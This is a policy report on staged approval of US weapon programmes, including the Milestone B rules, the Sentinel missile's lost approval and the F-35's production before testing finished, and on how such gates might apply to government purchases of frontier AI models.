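# Staged Safety Reviews for Government Purchases of Frontier AI: What Defence Milestone Decisions Can and Cannot Teach

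## How weapon programmes are approved in stages, and how governments buy AI models

A milestone review is a formal point at which an official decides whether a weapon programme may enter its next stage. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) reviews its largest weapon programmes this way several times, and each approval allows a larger commitment of money. Governments have also started to buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In principle they could buy those in stages too, paying for a model or letting staff use it only as it passes safety tests. Each stage would end in a gate, a decision point that the supplier has to pass before the government pays or puts the system into use.

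How much of the weapon approval process would apply to AI purchases depends on what the milestones do and on how paying for a radar that has not been built differs from paying for an existing AI model.

### The official who decides, and the memorandum

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review by Congress's audit office, the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its most expensive weapon systems, and a major programme now takes over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. For much of that time it is paying for something it cannot yet inspect, and splitting the commitment into stages limits how much it can lose on a bad idea.

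The strictest rules apply to major defence acquisition programmes, of which GAO reviewed 75. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, a programme qualifies if the Secretary of Defense designates it as one, or expects it to need more than $1 billion for research, development and testing or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars.

One person, the milestone decision authority, makes each milestone decision and is accountable for it. Under the U.S. Code's *Milestone decision authority*, this is by default the chief buying official of the service that runs the programme. The Secretary of Defense can appoint someone else on certain grounds, for example when the cost per unit has risen past a legal threshold. Services can also delegate the role. The Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026)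 describes a memorandum that delegates it as part of a reorganisation that took effect on 4 July 2026. Boards and staff advise the authority but have no vote under the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the Pentagon's governing instruction.

The authority judges a programme against exit criteria, which the programme must meet before its current stage may end, and entry criteria, which it must meet before the next stage may begin. The authority sets many of these one stage ahead. At Milestone A, for instance, it approves the exit criteria for the stage about to start and the entry criteria for the stage after that. An acquisition decision memorandum records the decision and any criteria that go with it. Because the memorandum is written before the test results come in, a programme manager who gets a bad result will find it harder to argue that the test didn't matter.

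The authority can tailor the content of each stage, and the timing and scope of each review, to the product, its risks and its urgency. The only requirements it cannot change are those Congress has written into law, and some of those laws allow waivers.

### From a need to full production

A programme starts with the materiel development decision, the first decision to look for a solution. The service brings a validated statement of what its forces lack and a plan for a study comparing ways to fill the gap. The authority decides at which stage the programme enters the process and which milestone it will face first, according to *Materiel Development Decision (MDD)* from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers. Nobody has chosen a product at this point, and the funding, which is small by Pentagon standards, pays for staff and analysis up to the next decision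 point, usually Milestone A.

Milestone A lets the programme start maturing its technology. The service now has a preferred solution and presents an acquisition strategy, a test strategy, a list of the technologies that still need work and an analysis of whether it can afford the system over its whole life. A major programme also needs an independent cost estimate and an independent assessment of technical risk. The authority must determine "with a high degree of confidence" that new technology will not delay the weapon. If a component would delay it, engineers have to mature that component separately from the programme. According to DAU's *Milestone A*, approval releases the final request for proposals for this stage. The contracts that follow normally pay several competing companies to demonstrate their technology.

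Before full development, the authority approves the request for proposals for the development contract at a less well-known decision point. The programme's requirements should be firm by then. Much of the decision-making happens here, because a programme can satisfy the requirements for Milestone B at this point and then revisit only what has changed significantly by the time it reaches that milestone.

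Milestone B approves full development and formally starts the programme. The service must show that it has adequately addressed every source of risk, from immature technology to manufacturing and cost, and that the programme is fully funded in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. The authority must also confirm that the programme meets legal conditions set by Congress in the U.S. Code. It then approves a baseline for the programme, fixes its exit criteria and sets the technical conditions for starting production. DAU's *Milestone B* describes this as the critical decision point, because it commits the buyer to a specific product, budget profile, choice of suppliers and schedule. Before Milestone B, a service can cancel the programme at fairly low cost. Afterwards, it has a large contract with a chosen company, and many people's jobs probably depend on both.

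Milestone C approves first production, usually a small batch at a low rate. The general criteria in DAU's *Milestone C* include a stable design that has performed acceptably in development tests, software as mature as the schedule calls for, no significant manufacturing risks, demonstrated cybersecurity and costs within the agreed caps. Approval allows the service to award the first production contracts, and the U.S. Code requires the authority to send Congress a summary report within 15 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that Congress pays for development out of research funds and typically moves a programme to procurement funds after Milestone C. With procurement funds, Congress normally approves the entire cost of a usable item, such as one aircraft, in a single year. Some programmes receive procurement money earlier, and ships and spacecraft may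 combine Milestones B and C, because a first ship costs too much to build only as a test article.

The full-rate production decision comes last. The authority looks at how the first batch performed in users' hands, whether the manufacturing processes are under control, and whether the service can maintain the system. Approval allows the large production contracts to go ahead. Units may already be using the weapon by then, since a commander can declare an initial capability once the first unit is equipped and trained.

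### Who does the testing

Several of these decisions depend on test results, and it matters who produces them. During development, the contractor runs some tests and the government runs others, and the programme manager records which is which in a master test plan. Programmes are supposed to use government test facilities unless they can show that an exception would save money. In either case, development testing checks whether the design does what the contract requires, and the results go first to a manager who has a schedule to keep.

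In operational testing, the intended users operate the system under realistic conditions. A separate test organisation within the service runs the tests and reaches its own conclusions. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must also report on whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable before the authority may approve production beyond the first batch. The authority can proceed even if the report is unfavourable. Some operational testing takes place before Milestone C, but the main round needs equipment that resembles what the factory will produce, which is one reason to build a small batch first. The Pentagon therefore buys some of the weapons before it has the best evidence about them.

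### An invented radar

Suppose the Air Force finds that its radars lose small drones beyond 40 kilometres. At the materiel development decision, an official confirms the gap and funds a year-long study, which concludes that a new ground radar is a better option than upgrading the old ones. At Milestone A, the authority approves $150 million for two companies to build competing prototypes and writes an exit criterion into the memorandum that a prototype must track a small drone at 80 kilometres. One company's prototype tracks a drone at 85 kilometres and the other's at 60. At Milestone B, the authority approves full development, and the Air Force signs a $1.1 billion contract with the first company. The new memorandum states that the radar must run for 400 hours between failures before it can go into production. Three years later, the company's own tests show 450 hours, but government testers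 working on a wet range in November get 290, and the authority postpones Milestone C. The company redesigns a cooling pump, the government repeats the test and gets 420 hours, and the authority approves a first batch of six radars. Air Force crews run those six for two months and find that they cannot reliably tell drones from geese. After a software fix and a second trial, the authority approves full-rate production of the remaining ninety.

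### A process under revision

The sequence may soon change. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that in November 2025 the Pentagon's leadership ordered an update of acquisition policy within 150 days to simplify reviews and consolidate milestones. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, lists a change to the umbrella instruction that month and a new process for setting requirements from January. It lists no new version of the instruction that contains the milestones, and that instruction still has a cost threshold from 2020.

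GAO's findings give reasons both for and against borrowing the defence model. GAO blames slow delivery partly on linear development, in which a programme fixes its requirements at the start and is then measured against them for years. Leading companies instead get a basic version to users early and revise it. But GAO's one new recommendation in 2026 was for a stricter entry condition. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and quick fielding entered it with immature technologies, and several made little progress in maturing them. GAO wants the Pentagon to require mature technology at the start, or to have programmes develop it separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Removing reviews does not by itself speed up delivery, because a programme that skips a hard question at the start may well spend years on it later.

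### What a government gets when it buys a frontier model

A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google makes a frontier model by training a very large neural network on text, computer code and other data. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and the model runs on specialised chips. The same model can summarise a contract, write software, translate an intercepted message or look for security flaws in a network. The developer chooses what to build and when to release it, without a requirements document from a military service.

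A frontier AI model can reach a government user in several ways. The simplest is a direct contract with the developer, under which officials use a chat application or connect their own software to the model. The model normally stays on computers that the developer owns or rents. The Pentagon has its own agreements with frontier developers. An agency can also buy access through a cloud company, which is convenient if it already has a cloud contract and has checked the cloud's security. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's. A model can also be included in a contractor's product. Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced in 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies within its own software. If a developer publishes a model's weights, an agency can run the model on its own machines without any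 of these arrangements.

How an agency buys a model affects what the agency can find out about it. An agency that contracts directly with the developer can ask for test results and make the answer a term of the deal. An agency that buys a planning tool from a contractor may have no contract with the developer, and the contractor may be free to swap the model. The agency's technical insight (its own ability to obtain, understand and check evidence about what it is buying) then depends on what the contractor knows and is willing to pass on.

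Unlike a weapon programme, all of these routes involve a product that is already on sale. The government did not pay for its development, so it has no development money to hold back. The purchase looks more like the Pentagon's deals for ordinary office and database software. MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Issues New IT Category Management Policy* (2026) reports a $9.7 billion agreement with Dell for Microsoft products and services and a $7 billion one with Oracle. The Dell agreement is more than twice the procurement threshold for a major weapon programme, but size alone would not bring such a deal under the milestones, because the legal thresholds leave out automated information systems, whether bought as products or services. The definition also excludes programmes on the separate software route. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon treats many services as running expenses and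 pays for them outside the procurement accounts. A subscription to a model would probably count as one of these services. If so, it would never move from research money to procurement money, the change that Milestone C usually marks.

A hosted model can also change after the buyer has accepted it. The six radars from the first batch stay as they are until someone modifies them, but a developer can update a model or retire an old version for all its customers at once. An approval would therefore have to apply to a specific version, and someone would have to decide which changes require a new approval.

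A government can still approve other things in stages, such as the number of users, the sensitivity of the data, the tasks it allows and the renewal of the contract. The evidence for each decision would come from a safety assessment, which tests and analyses whether a model can cause, or help cause, serious harm and how reliably it behaves. Testers might check whether the model gives useful help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, or let it work unattended in a simulated network and see whether it follows its instructions. To act on the results, the government needs a purchase condition, which is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win, keep or be paid under a government contract. A condition might require the developer to hand over its test results before the contract is signed, or to give 30 days' notice before it replaces the model.

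A purchase condition is weaker than a milestone in one respect. If the authority refuses Milestone B, the radar probably never gets built, because nobody else is paying for it. A developer can still sell a frontier model to everyone else after an agency turns it down, and the refusal will lead the developer to fix the model only if it wants the government's business enough.

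## The conditions for Milestone B, and how the Sentinel missile lost its approval

Congress set the conditions for Milestone B, the approval for full development, in section 4252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which is less than two printed pages long. A government could use the section as a template for buying anything in stages. It sets conditions for approval, requires a signed record, requires that people outside the department be notified, requires changes to be reported, and allows the approval to be withdrawn.

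Congress loosened the conditions in December 2024 and again a year later. The Pentagon had withdrawn the Milestone B approval of the Sentinel nuclear missile, one of its largest programmes, in July 2024. Sentinel is therefore a good case for judging how much withdrawing an approval can achieve.

### What the official has to do

The milestone decision authority has three general duties before it approves a programme. It must have enough information to justify starting full development. It must ensure that the service has made appropriate trade-offs among cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance, so that the system is affordable both per unit and over its life. The service's civilian secretary and most senior officer must agree with those trade-offs. Finally, the authority must ensure that there are sound plans for getting from development to production.

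A list of factors, 14 of which remain, sets out the detailed conditions. Two of the factors concern engineering. The programme must have had a preliminary design review, in which engineers check whether the basic design can meet the requirements, followed by a formal assessment. The technology must also have been demonstrated in a relevant environment, meaning conditions close to those of real use. For a radar component, that might mean testing it under heat, dust and vibration as well as on a laboratory bench.

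Several factors concern money. The programme must be affordable compared with other ways of doing the same job, and the Pentagon must expect to have the funding. The estimates of lifetime cost and schedule must be reasonable, and the Pentagon's independent cost office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), must concur with them. The programme also needs estimates of the price per unit and the date of the first usable capability. Other factors cover market research (including whether a commercial product would do), a study of alternatives or early experiments with a military command, plans for maintenance, and plans to acquire the technical data that maintenance requires. One factor applies only to ships, and another requires compliance with all relevant Pentagon policies.

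Few of these factors have a pass mark. A programme can satisfy the design review factor even if the review went badly, because the factor requires only that the review and the assessment took place. People can also disagree about which environments are relevant. Congress chooses the topics, but the authority sets the numbers in each programme's exit criteria, such as the invented radar's 400 hours between failures.

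When the authority grants approval, it signs a written record confirming that it considered the factors. It must also keep records of the basis for its decision. Within 15 days it sends the signed record to the defence committees of Congress, any of which can ask for an explanation or the underlying documents. The committees have no vote on the approval, although Congress can cut the programme's budget later.

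An approval can also go out of date. The programme manager must immediately tell the authority about any change that alters the basis of the decision or makes the programme very different from what the authority was shown. The authority may then rescind the approval if it decides the approval is no longer valid. This arrangement relies heavily on goodwill, because the manager has to report news that could end his or her own programme, and the authority does not have to act on it. An AI buyer would want the same kind of notice from a developer that updates its model.

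### From certifying to considering

Congress created the section in January 2006 as a certification, and by the end of that year it listed ten conditions. In 2009 Congress tightened it by requiring the authority to base its judgement of the technology on an independent review by the Pentagon's research chief, and by requiring CAPE to agree with the plan's cost and schedule estimates. But the same law dropped the condition that a programme "demonstrates a high likelihood of accomplishing its intended mission". Congress kept adding conditions over the following decade, and by 2021 there were sixteen lettered conditions and a few others.

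The defence authorisation act of December 2024 changed the section's title from "certification required before" Milestone B approval to "factors to be considered before" it, and rewrote the contents to match.

| | Before December 2024 | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The official certifies or determines that the programme meets them | The official confirms having considered them |
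| Exceptions | The official can waive conditions to meet critical national security objectives | The section has no waiver, and an official who has considered a factor does not need one |
| Budget documents | They must show prominently that a programme with a waiver has not met all the conditions | No such requirement |
| Delegation | The official cannot delegate the certification or the waiver | The section has no ban on delegation |
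| Notice to Congress | A brief summary report, which from 2017 included an assessment by a senior testing official | The written record of the decision |

Suppose the company building the hypothetical radar had tested a crucial chip only on a laboratory bench. Under the old wording, the official could wait for a proper demonstration, refuse approval, or sign a waiver that would be noted in the programme's budget documents until the programme met the condition. Under the present wording, the official can consider the chip, accept the risk and approve the programme, and the record could be the same as if the chip had survived a year in the desert.

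I think the main loss here is to people who come along later, such as auditors and congressional committees.

If an official certified something false, others could check the claim and hold it against the official, but an official who says only that he or she considered the matter has claimed very little.

The change has some merit. The three general duties still use the word "ensure", and an official who ignored a failed test would find it awkward to explain that to a committee. A long list of certifications also encourages staff to write statements that are barely true. Under the new wording, an official can admit that a technology isn't ready and give reasons for going ahead anyway, though the law does not require the official to put any such admission in writing.

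It also matters whose judgement the official relies on. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO described an Army effort to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, for which two companies are building competing prototypes. The programme office assessed the critical technologies itself and found some of them less mature than the companies had reported. Officials were not certain why, but thought the companies might be using a looser definition of maturity. An official who considered only the companies' reports would have overestimated how mature some of the technologies were. An AI contract under which an agency "considers" a developer's safety assessment would have the same weakness, and the agency could comply by reading a bad result and going ahead with the purchase anyway.

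The second loosening was smaller. Congress cut the list from 15 factors to 14 in December 2025, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The removed factor concerned the Joint Requirements Oversight Council's analysis of what the weapon needed to do. The council is a panel of senior officers from across the services. The Secretary of Defense had ordered a reform of the joint requirements process a month earlier, so the removal probably had more to do with that reform than with any wish to weaken Milestone B. Still, it took away a check by people outside the service that wants the weapon.

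The 2024 rewrite kept the determination for Milestone A in section 4251. The authority must determine in writing, among other things, that the programme has a plan to reduce the risks it has identified. After the rewrite, the law therefore required a firmer statement from an official releasing money for prototypes than from one approving full development, which costs far more.

Some programmes never face these conditions because they take a faster route. The Army's new radar for the Patriot air defence system began as a rapid prototyping effort and joined the milestone process only at the start of production in April 2025, later than Milestone B would normally come. GAO counted 23 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes on the faster route in 2026, with planned spending of at least $49 billion.

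### Sentinel's cost breach

Sentinel is an intercontinental ballistic missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Air Force plans to buy 634 missiles, plus 25 for development and testing, so that it can keep 400 deployed. The Air Force also originally planned to modernise 450 silos and more than 600 facilities. Development started in September 2020, when the stricter certification was still in force.

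In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel's unit cost had risen from $118 million to at least $162 million in 2020 dollars, an increase of at least 37%. That triggered the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a law on cost growth in major programmes. A breach is "critical" when the unit cost rises at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. The programme then ends unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would be adequate.

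If the programme continues, the Pentagon must rescind its most recent milestone approval and restructure the programme to deal with the cause of the cost growth. The programme then needs a new approval before the Pentagon signs new contracts, takes up options or widens existing contracts. The approving authority can make exceptions where they are necessary to restructure the programme without wasting resources.

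Sentinel lost its approval under the Nunn-McCurdy cost law, which works quite differently from the power to rescind in section 4252. Once a programme crosses Nunn-McCurdy's numerical threshold, it ends unless a senior official vouches for it. Section 4252 relies on a manager to report problems, and the approval stands unless the authority chooses to rescind it.

*Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that officials blame most of the trouble on the ground infrastructure, not the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of Minuteman's infrastructure, but analysis showed that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) lists further deficiencies that led to the breach, including the lack of an integrated master schedule, immature software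 development tools and an unfinished design for the launch facility.

Milestone B is supposed to catch this kind of problem. Sentinel passed it under the certification requirement, with the independent reviews that Congress added in 2009, yet the silo design still wasn't settled more than five years later. So it would be a mistake to put too much weight on the difference between certifying and considering, because a certification can be no more reliable than its assumptions. One of Sentinel's was that the Air Force could put the new missile into the old silos.

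### Two years without an approval

The Pentagon finished its review in July 2024 and certified that Sentinel should continue, but the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment rescinded the programme's Milestone B approval and baselines. CAPE estimated that a "reasonably modified" Sentinel would cost $141 billion.

The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) describes "critical technical work" continuing throughout the restructuring on the missile, launch systems and command centres. Engineers completed qualification tests of the first-stage rocket motor in March 2025 and the second-stage motor that July. By the autumn, the programme had assembled a complete three-stage missile for ground tests. In early 2026, builders were working on the first of three permanent command centres, and the Air Force planned to break ground on a prototype silo in Utah in February. *Sentinel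 ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the programme stacked an inert missile upright in September 2026, a step towards flight tests in 2027.

Sentinel also continued to receive funding after it lost its approval to be in development. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $4.1 billion for the missile's research, development and testing, and Congress authorised $3.8 billion. A separate budget law had already provided $2.5 billion for "risk reduction activities" on the programme, and the Pentagon counted on $1.5 billion from that law in its request.

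The government had little choice but to continue with Sentinel. Congress requires the Air Force to keep at least 400 of these missiles on alert, spread across at least 450 silos, and Air Force officials said in January 2024 that they saw no "viable" way to extend Minuteman's life over the long term. According to GAO, the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman through 2050 anyway, 14 years longer than planned, because Sentinel is late. A supplier has little reason to fear losing an approval when it is the only supplier and the buyer is legally required to own the product.

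Losing the approval did, however, make the Air Force rethink the programme. In spring 2025 the service decided to build new silos instead of refitting the old ones. It now says this avoids unpredictable costs and the hazards of digging out 450 structures that all differ. The Army Corps of Engineers will reportedly manage some of the ground work in place of Northrop Grumman. The Air Force is also re-examining its requirements to make the ground systems simpler and cheaper. GAO calls the restructuring an opportunity to fix fundamental problems, and says the results will depend on how far the Air Force uses it. The service probably would not have reopened so many decisions at once if it had kept its approval and its old baselines.

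The Air Force aims to win a new Milestone B approval by the end of 2026 and to deliver a first capability in the early 2030s. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that new cost figures were not yet ready. In October, the Air Force began a supplementary environmental study because up to 120 of the 450 new silos could be on land it doesn't own. If the Air Force keeps to its schedule, the authority will probably approve development before the study is complete and the sites for those silos are certain. An assumption about silos caused the last breach, so confirming the sites would be a good condition to write into the new approval.

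### Whether the reviews control costs

Sentinel is one unusually large programme. The Pentagon has held these reviews for a long time, but there is surprisingly little evidence on what they achieve in general.

The burden of milestone reviews is easier to measure than their benefit. For *Acquisition Reform* (2015), GAO surveyed 24 programmes about the paperwork for their most recent milestone. On average, the programmes spent 5,600 staff days over more than two years documenting up to 49 information requirements, the equivalent of about 25 people working for a year. Up to 56 organisations at eight levels could review the documents. The acquisition officials GAO surveyed did not place a high value on almost half of the requirements.

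For a programme worth several billion dollars, 25 salaries are a minor expense. The two years matter more, although engineers can do other work in the meantime. The survey respondents had to write the documents, and they may well undervalue those meant to let somebody else check their work. The 2024 change to section 4252 may not save much of this effort, because an official still needs a cost estimate, a design review and a maintenance plan to consider.

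As for benefits, David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, has compared cost growth under successive sets of review rules. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process on Cost Growth of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, by McNicol and Linda Wu (2014), grouped programmes by the rules in force when they passed Milestone B or its earlier equivalent, and by whether defence budgets were tight or generous at the time. Unit costs grew much more in programmes approved in tight years. Changes in the rules made little clear difference by comparison.

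A likely explanation is that a service competing for scarce money has a strong reason to believe an optimistic estimate, and so does its contractor. If that's right, the pressure on the people at the review matters more than the wording of the conditions. But the study compares different review rules, so it cannot show what would happen without reviews.

GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems Acquisition* reports a more favourable result. In fiscal year 2017, GAO found that cost growth in systems under development since 2009, when the Pentagon began major reforms, was 75%, or $36 billion, lower than growth over the previous ten years. GAO also found that the estimated cost of programmes started since 2010 fell by $5.6 billion between 2016 and 2017, while the cost of the rest of the portfolio rose by $60.3 billion.

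These differences are large, and the tighter certification was part of the 2009 reforms, but those reforms came as a package, so it's hard to credit any one of them. Newer programmes have also had less time to run into trouble. Sentinel started development in September 2020 and reported its breach more than three years later, so it would probably have counted as a success in a similar comparison in 2022.

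GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) found that the costliest programmes have consistently exceeded their cost estimates and schedules since 1990, a period that includes both the creation of the Milestone B certification and its tightening. GAO partly blames a budget process in which programmes must secure long-term funding before the Pentagon knows what the military needs. This fits McNicol's findings fairly well, since a review held after a service has fought for a programme's funding comes late in the decision to buy it.

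A second GAO report with the same main title, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, came out on 3 December 2026. It compares each service's reform plans with the practices of leading companies, focusing on how services set requirements and manage groups of related programmes, not on milestone reviews. GAO found that weaknesses in those areas, such as difficulty in using feedback from troops, contributed to billions of dollars of spending on capabilities that did not consistently meet military needs. A milestone review is poorly placed to prevent this because the authority checks a programme against its requirements, so a programme with the wrong requirements can pass every review and still fail to meet those needs.

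### The case for the 2025 reform, and the reply

The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025, which ordered reviews to be simplified and milestones consolidated, is based on the view that slowness is itself a danger. According to GAO, its aims include rebuilding the industrial base, giving the acquisition workforce more authority and making purchasing as flexible as possible. GAO shares much of this concern about delay and has warned that adversaries can take up new technology faster than American programmes deliver it. Delay also creates safety risks, which the Air Force may face if it has to keep a missile from 1970 working until 2050.

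The reformers also want fewer people to be able to hold up a decision, and one person to answer for it. Sentinel is an early example. In August 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth created a single post to manage several major Air Force programmes, including Sentinel, Minuteman III and the B-21 bomber. General Dale White, who holds the post, reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. White says the arrangement "allows us to resolve tradeoffs quickly" while preserving discipline. That seems plausible for Sentinel, because its missile, silos and land depend on one another and used to have separate chains of command.

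GAO's December report even suggests the services have been too cautious. Their plans did not fully provide for iterative development or give portfolio managers the power to make trade-offs, partly because the services were reluctant to hand over that power.

Independent evidence may be at risk when a single manager has both the power to decide and a deadline to meet. In February 2026, the Air Force and GAO gave different accounts of Sentinel. The Air Force cited its rocket tests and design reviews as "tangible evidence of technical maturity", and planned a first launch from a pad in 2027. GAO reported that the first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028, and that the Air Force and its contractor had not yet finalised the software design. Defense One (2026) noted that GAO also criticised the Air Force for having no risk management plan for the most complex project it has ever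 undertaken. Both accounts may be accurate about the facts they include, but an official who had only the Air Force's version would be much more optimistic that the programme was ready for Milestone B.

Independent checks need staff as well as rules. Most of the programmes that GAO surveyed for its July assessment reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing people who left. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that GAO also warned that month that, after workforce reductions, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Crews can work around a problem such as a radar that confuses drones with geese only if someone has tested the radar and recorded the problem.

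## The F-35: buying aircraft before testing was complete

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and also sells to allies. A 1989 law is supposed to keep the Pentagon from buying weapons in bulk before it knows whether they work. But F-35 production started in 2006, and operational testing did not finish until September 2023. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production six months later, US forces already had around 650 of the 2,470 F-35s it plans to buy.

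### The operational test law

Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed operational testing and the Director of the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) has reported on the results and on whether the testing was adequate. Before the final decision on full-rate production, the defence committees of Congress must receive the same text of the report as the Secretary of Defense, so that nobody can soften it for Congress.

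The law also requires the Director to approve the test plan, including its funding, before testing starts, and to decide how many units the testers need. The contractor's employees can take part only in work they would also do when the weapon is in combat. An assessment based only on computer models or paperwork doesn't count as a test.

However, the programme pays for the tests from its own funds, which gives its managers some influence over what the testers can do. In its March 2026 assessment, *F-35 Lightning II*, DOT&E complained that funding and contracting delays had made it hard for test teams to get the eight fully equipped aircraft they need for a trial.

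The law lets the Pentagon go ahead after an unfavourable report, and it sets no limit on how much the Pentagon can buy before the report arrives. Under a separate section, the U.S. Code's *Major systems*, officials set the quantity for low-rate production while the weapon is still in development, and they can raise it later. If they choose more than 10% of the planned total, the Secretary must tell Congress why, according to the version in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). "Low rate" therefore refers to a legal stage, during which a factory can build many aircraft.

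Congress has worried for decades about buying weapons before testing is complete. In the mid-1990s, two senators asked GAO to examine whether weapons from low-rate production performed adequately and whether the law governing such production was strong enough.

### Seventeen years of low-rate production

Ten percent of the planned US F-35 fleet would be 247 aircraft. DOT&E counted 812 deliveries to US forces by the end of September 2025, including 158 aircraft with an upgrade that the Pentagon first accepted in July 2024. Nearly all of the other 654 aircraft (26% of the planned fleet) must have arrived before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

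GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's first baseline, in October 2001, put the cost of developing and buying the aircraft at $233 billion. By March 2012 the estimate was nearly $396 billion, after the programme breached the same cost-growth law that Sentinel later breached. By December 2023 it was $485 billion. The original development programme finished more than a decade late. GAO named two major causes of the cost growth and delays: the Pentagon knew too little about the design when it committed to it, and development overlapped heavily with production. The most recent increases stem more from upgrades that the Pentagon added later.

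The overlap also left the services with aircraft that need repairs. Every batch of F-35s has included aircraft that don't fully meet the contract specifications. Lockheed has to request permission for each kind of deviation, and since 2018 the average aircraft has arrived with about 40 deviations. Of 830 recorded deviations, 475 were still open in March 2025, and some had been open for 15 years. Programme officials told GAO that most resulted from the choice to develop and build the aircraft at the same time. Durability tests, which simulate years of flying, showed that some parts cracked early or would not last the required 8,000 flight hours. Lockheed had already installed those parts in finished aircraft.

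In June 2025 the programme asked for more than $283 million to correct some of these defects, among other things. The full cost of refitting the early aircraft is unknown. After almost 20 years of production, the Pentagon had poor technical insight into the aircraft's known faults. The programme's database contained no costs, risk levels or repair schedules, and the details were spread over hundreds of documents. Officials said that most of the deviations were low-risk but could not give GAO data to support this.

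### Refusing deliveries, then accepting them at a discount

In March 2024, the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 while refusing to accept the newest aircraft because of problems with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). This $1.9 billion upgrade includes a new main computer, more memory and new cockpit displays, and many of the weapons and sensors planned for the F-35 depend on it. Lockheed had moved production to the new hardware before the computer's design was mature and before the software was stable. Test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably, and there were problems with the radar and the displays. Lockheed parked the undelivered aircraft and kept building more.

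The Pentagon ended its refusal in July 2024 because officials decided that letting more than 100 aircraft pile up at Lockheed's sites was too risky. By then the programme had a cut-down version of the software, which was more stable because it disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The Pentagon agreed to accept aircraft with this software and use them for training. That month, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe warned, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

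The Pentagon also began withholding about $5 million per aircraft. Losey (2024) reported in *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* that it would do so until the new aircraft could fly in combat. GAO describes a more gradual arrangement, in which Lockheed receives part of the money when it meets certain criteria, such as showing that the weapons work or completing the new main computer. This is a gate inside a production contract, because the buyer takes delivery but keeps some of the money until the supplier passes specific tests.

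In September 2025, Breaking Defense reported a $24.3 billion deal for 296 more F-35s, or about $82 million each. At that price, the $5 million withheld per aircraft is about 6%. The Pentagon had accepted 174 of the training-only aircraft by May 2025, so it could have been withholding up to $870 million. That is a large sum even for Lockheed, but the company could collect roughly 94% of the price of a fighter that wasn't ready for combat, and it could still earn the rest.

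It is hard to know whether Lockheed would have moved more slowly without the withheld payments, but the results were still poor. By the end of September 2025, 14 months after deliveries resumed, Lockheed had delivered no combat-capable TR-3 aircraft to US forces. The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) attributes this to the cut-down software. Lockheed expected to start delivering combat-capable aircraft in 2026, about three years late.

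No one had completed dedicated operational testing of an F-35 with TR-3 by that date either. The full-rate approval rests on tests of the older configuration, while the factory builds the new one. DOT&E's experience with the older aircraft suggests that test results for one version may not hold for the next. In fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the older aircraft's latest software, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. The operational test law also covers major subprogrammes, and the Pentagon is turning the F-35's modernisation into one. That could create another gate, but the services may have several hundred upgraded aircraft before the programme reaches it.

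### Bonuses for late aircraft

While the Pentagon was withholding money for missing capabilities, it was also paying bonuses meant to get aircraft delivered on time. GAO found that Lockheed earned hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees while its deliveries were getting later. Under one contract, the company could earn part of the on-time fee for an aircraft up to 60 days late, with the amount falling each day. The average delay was 61 days in 2023 and 238 days in 2024, when all 110 aircraft arrived late.

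Under the next contract, Lockheed was on course to lose nearly all of the on-time fee because of TR-3. The programme then changed the contract to redirect more than $100 million of unearned fees to Lockheed's software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, hardware and test equipment. Officials believed that this would address the causes of the delays, and better laboratories may well reduce delays more than a penalty would. But the change also gave Lockheed a second chance to earn money it had missed, which makes the next deadline less believable.

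The engine contract did include penalties. Pratt & Whitney lost more than $10 million for late engines but still earned tens of millions overall, because it did well on quality tests and assembly time. All 123 engines it delivered in 2024 were late.

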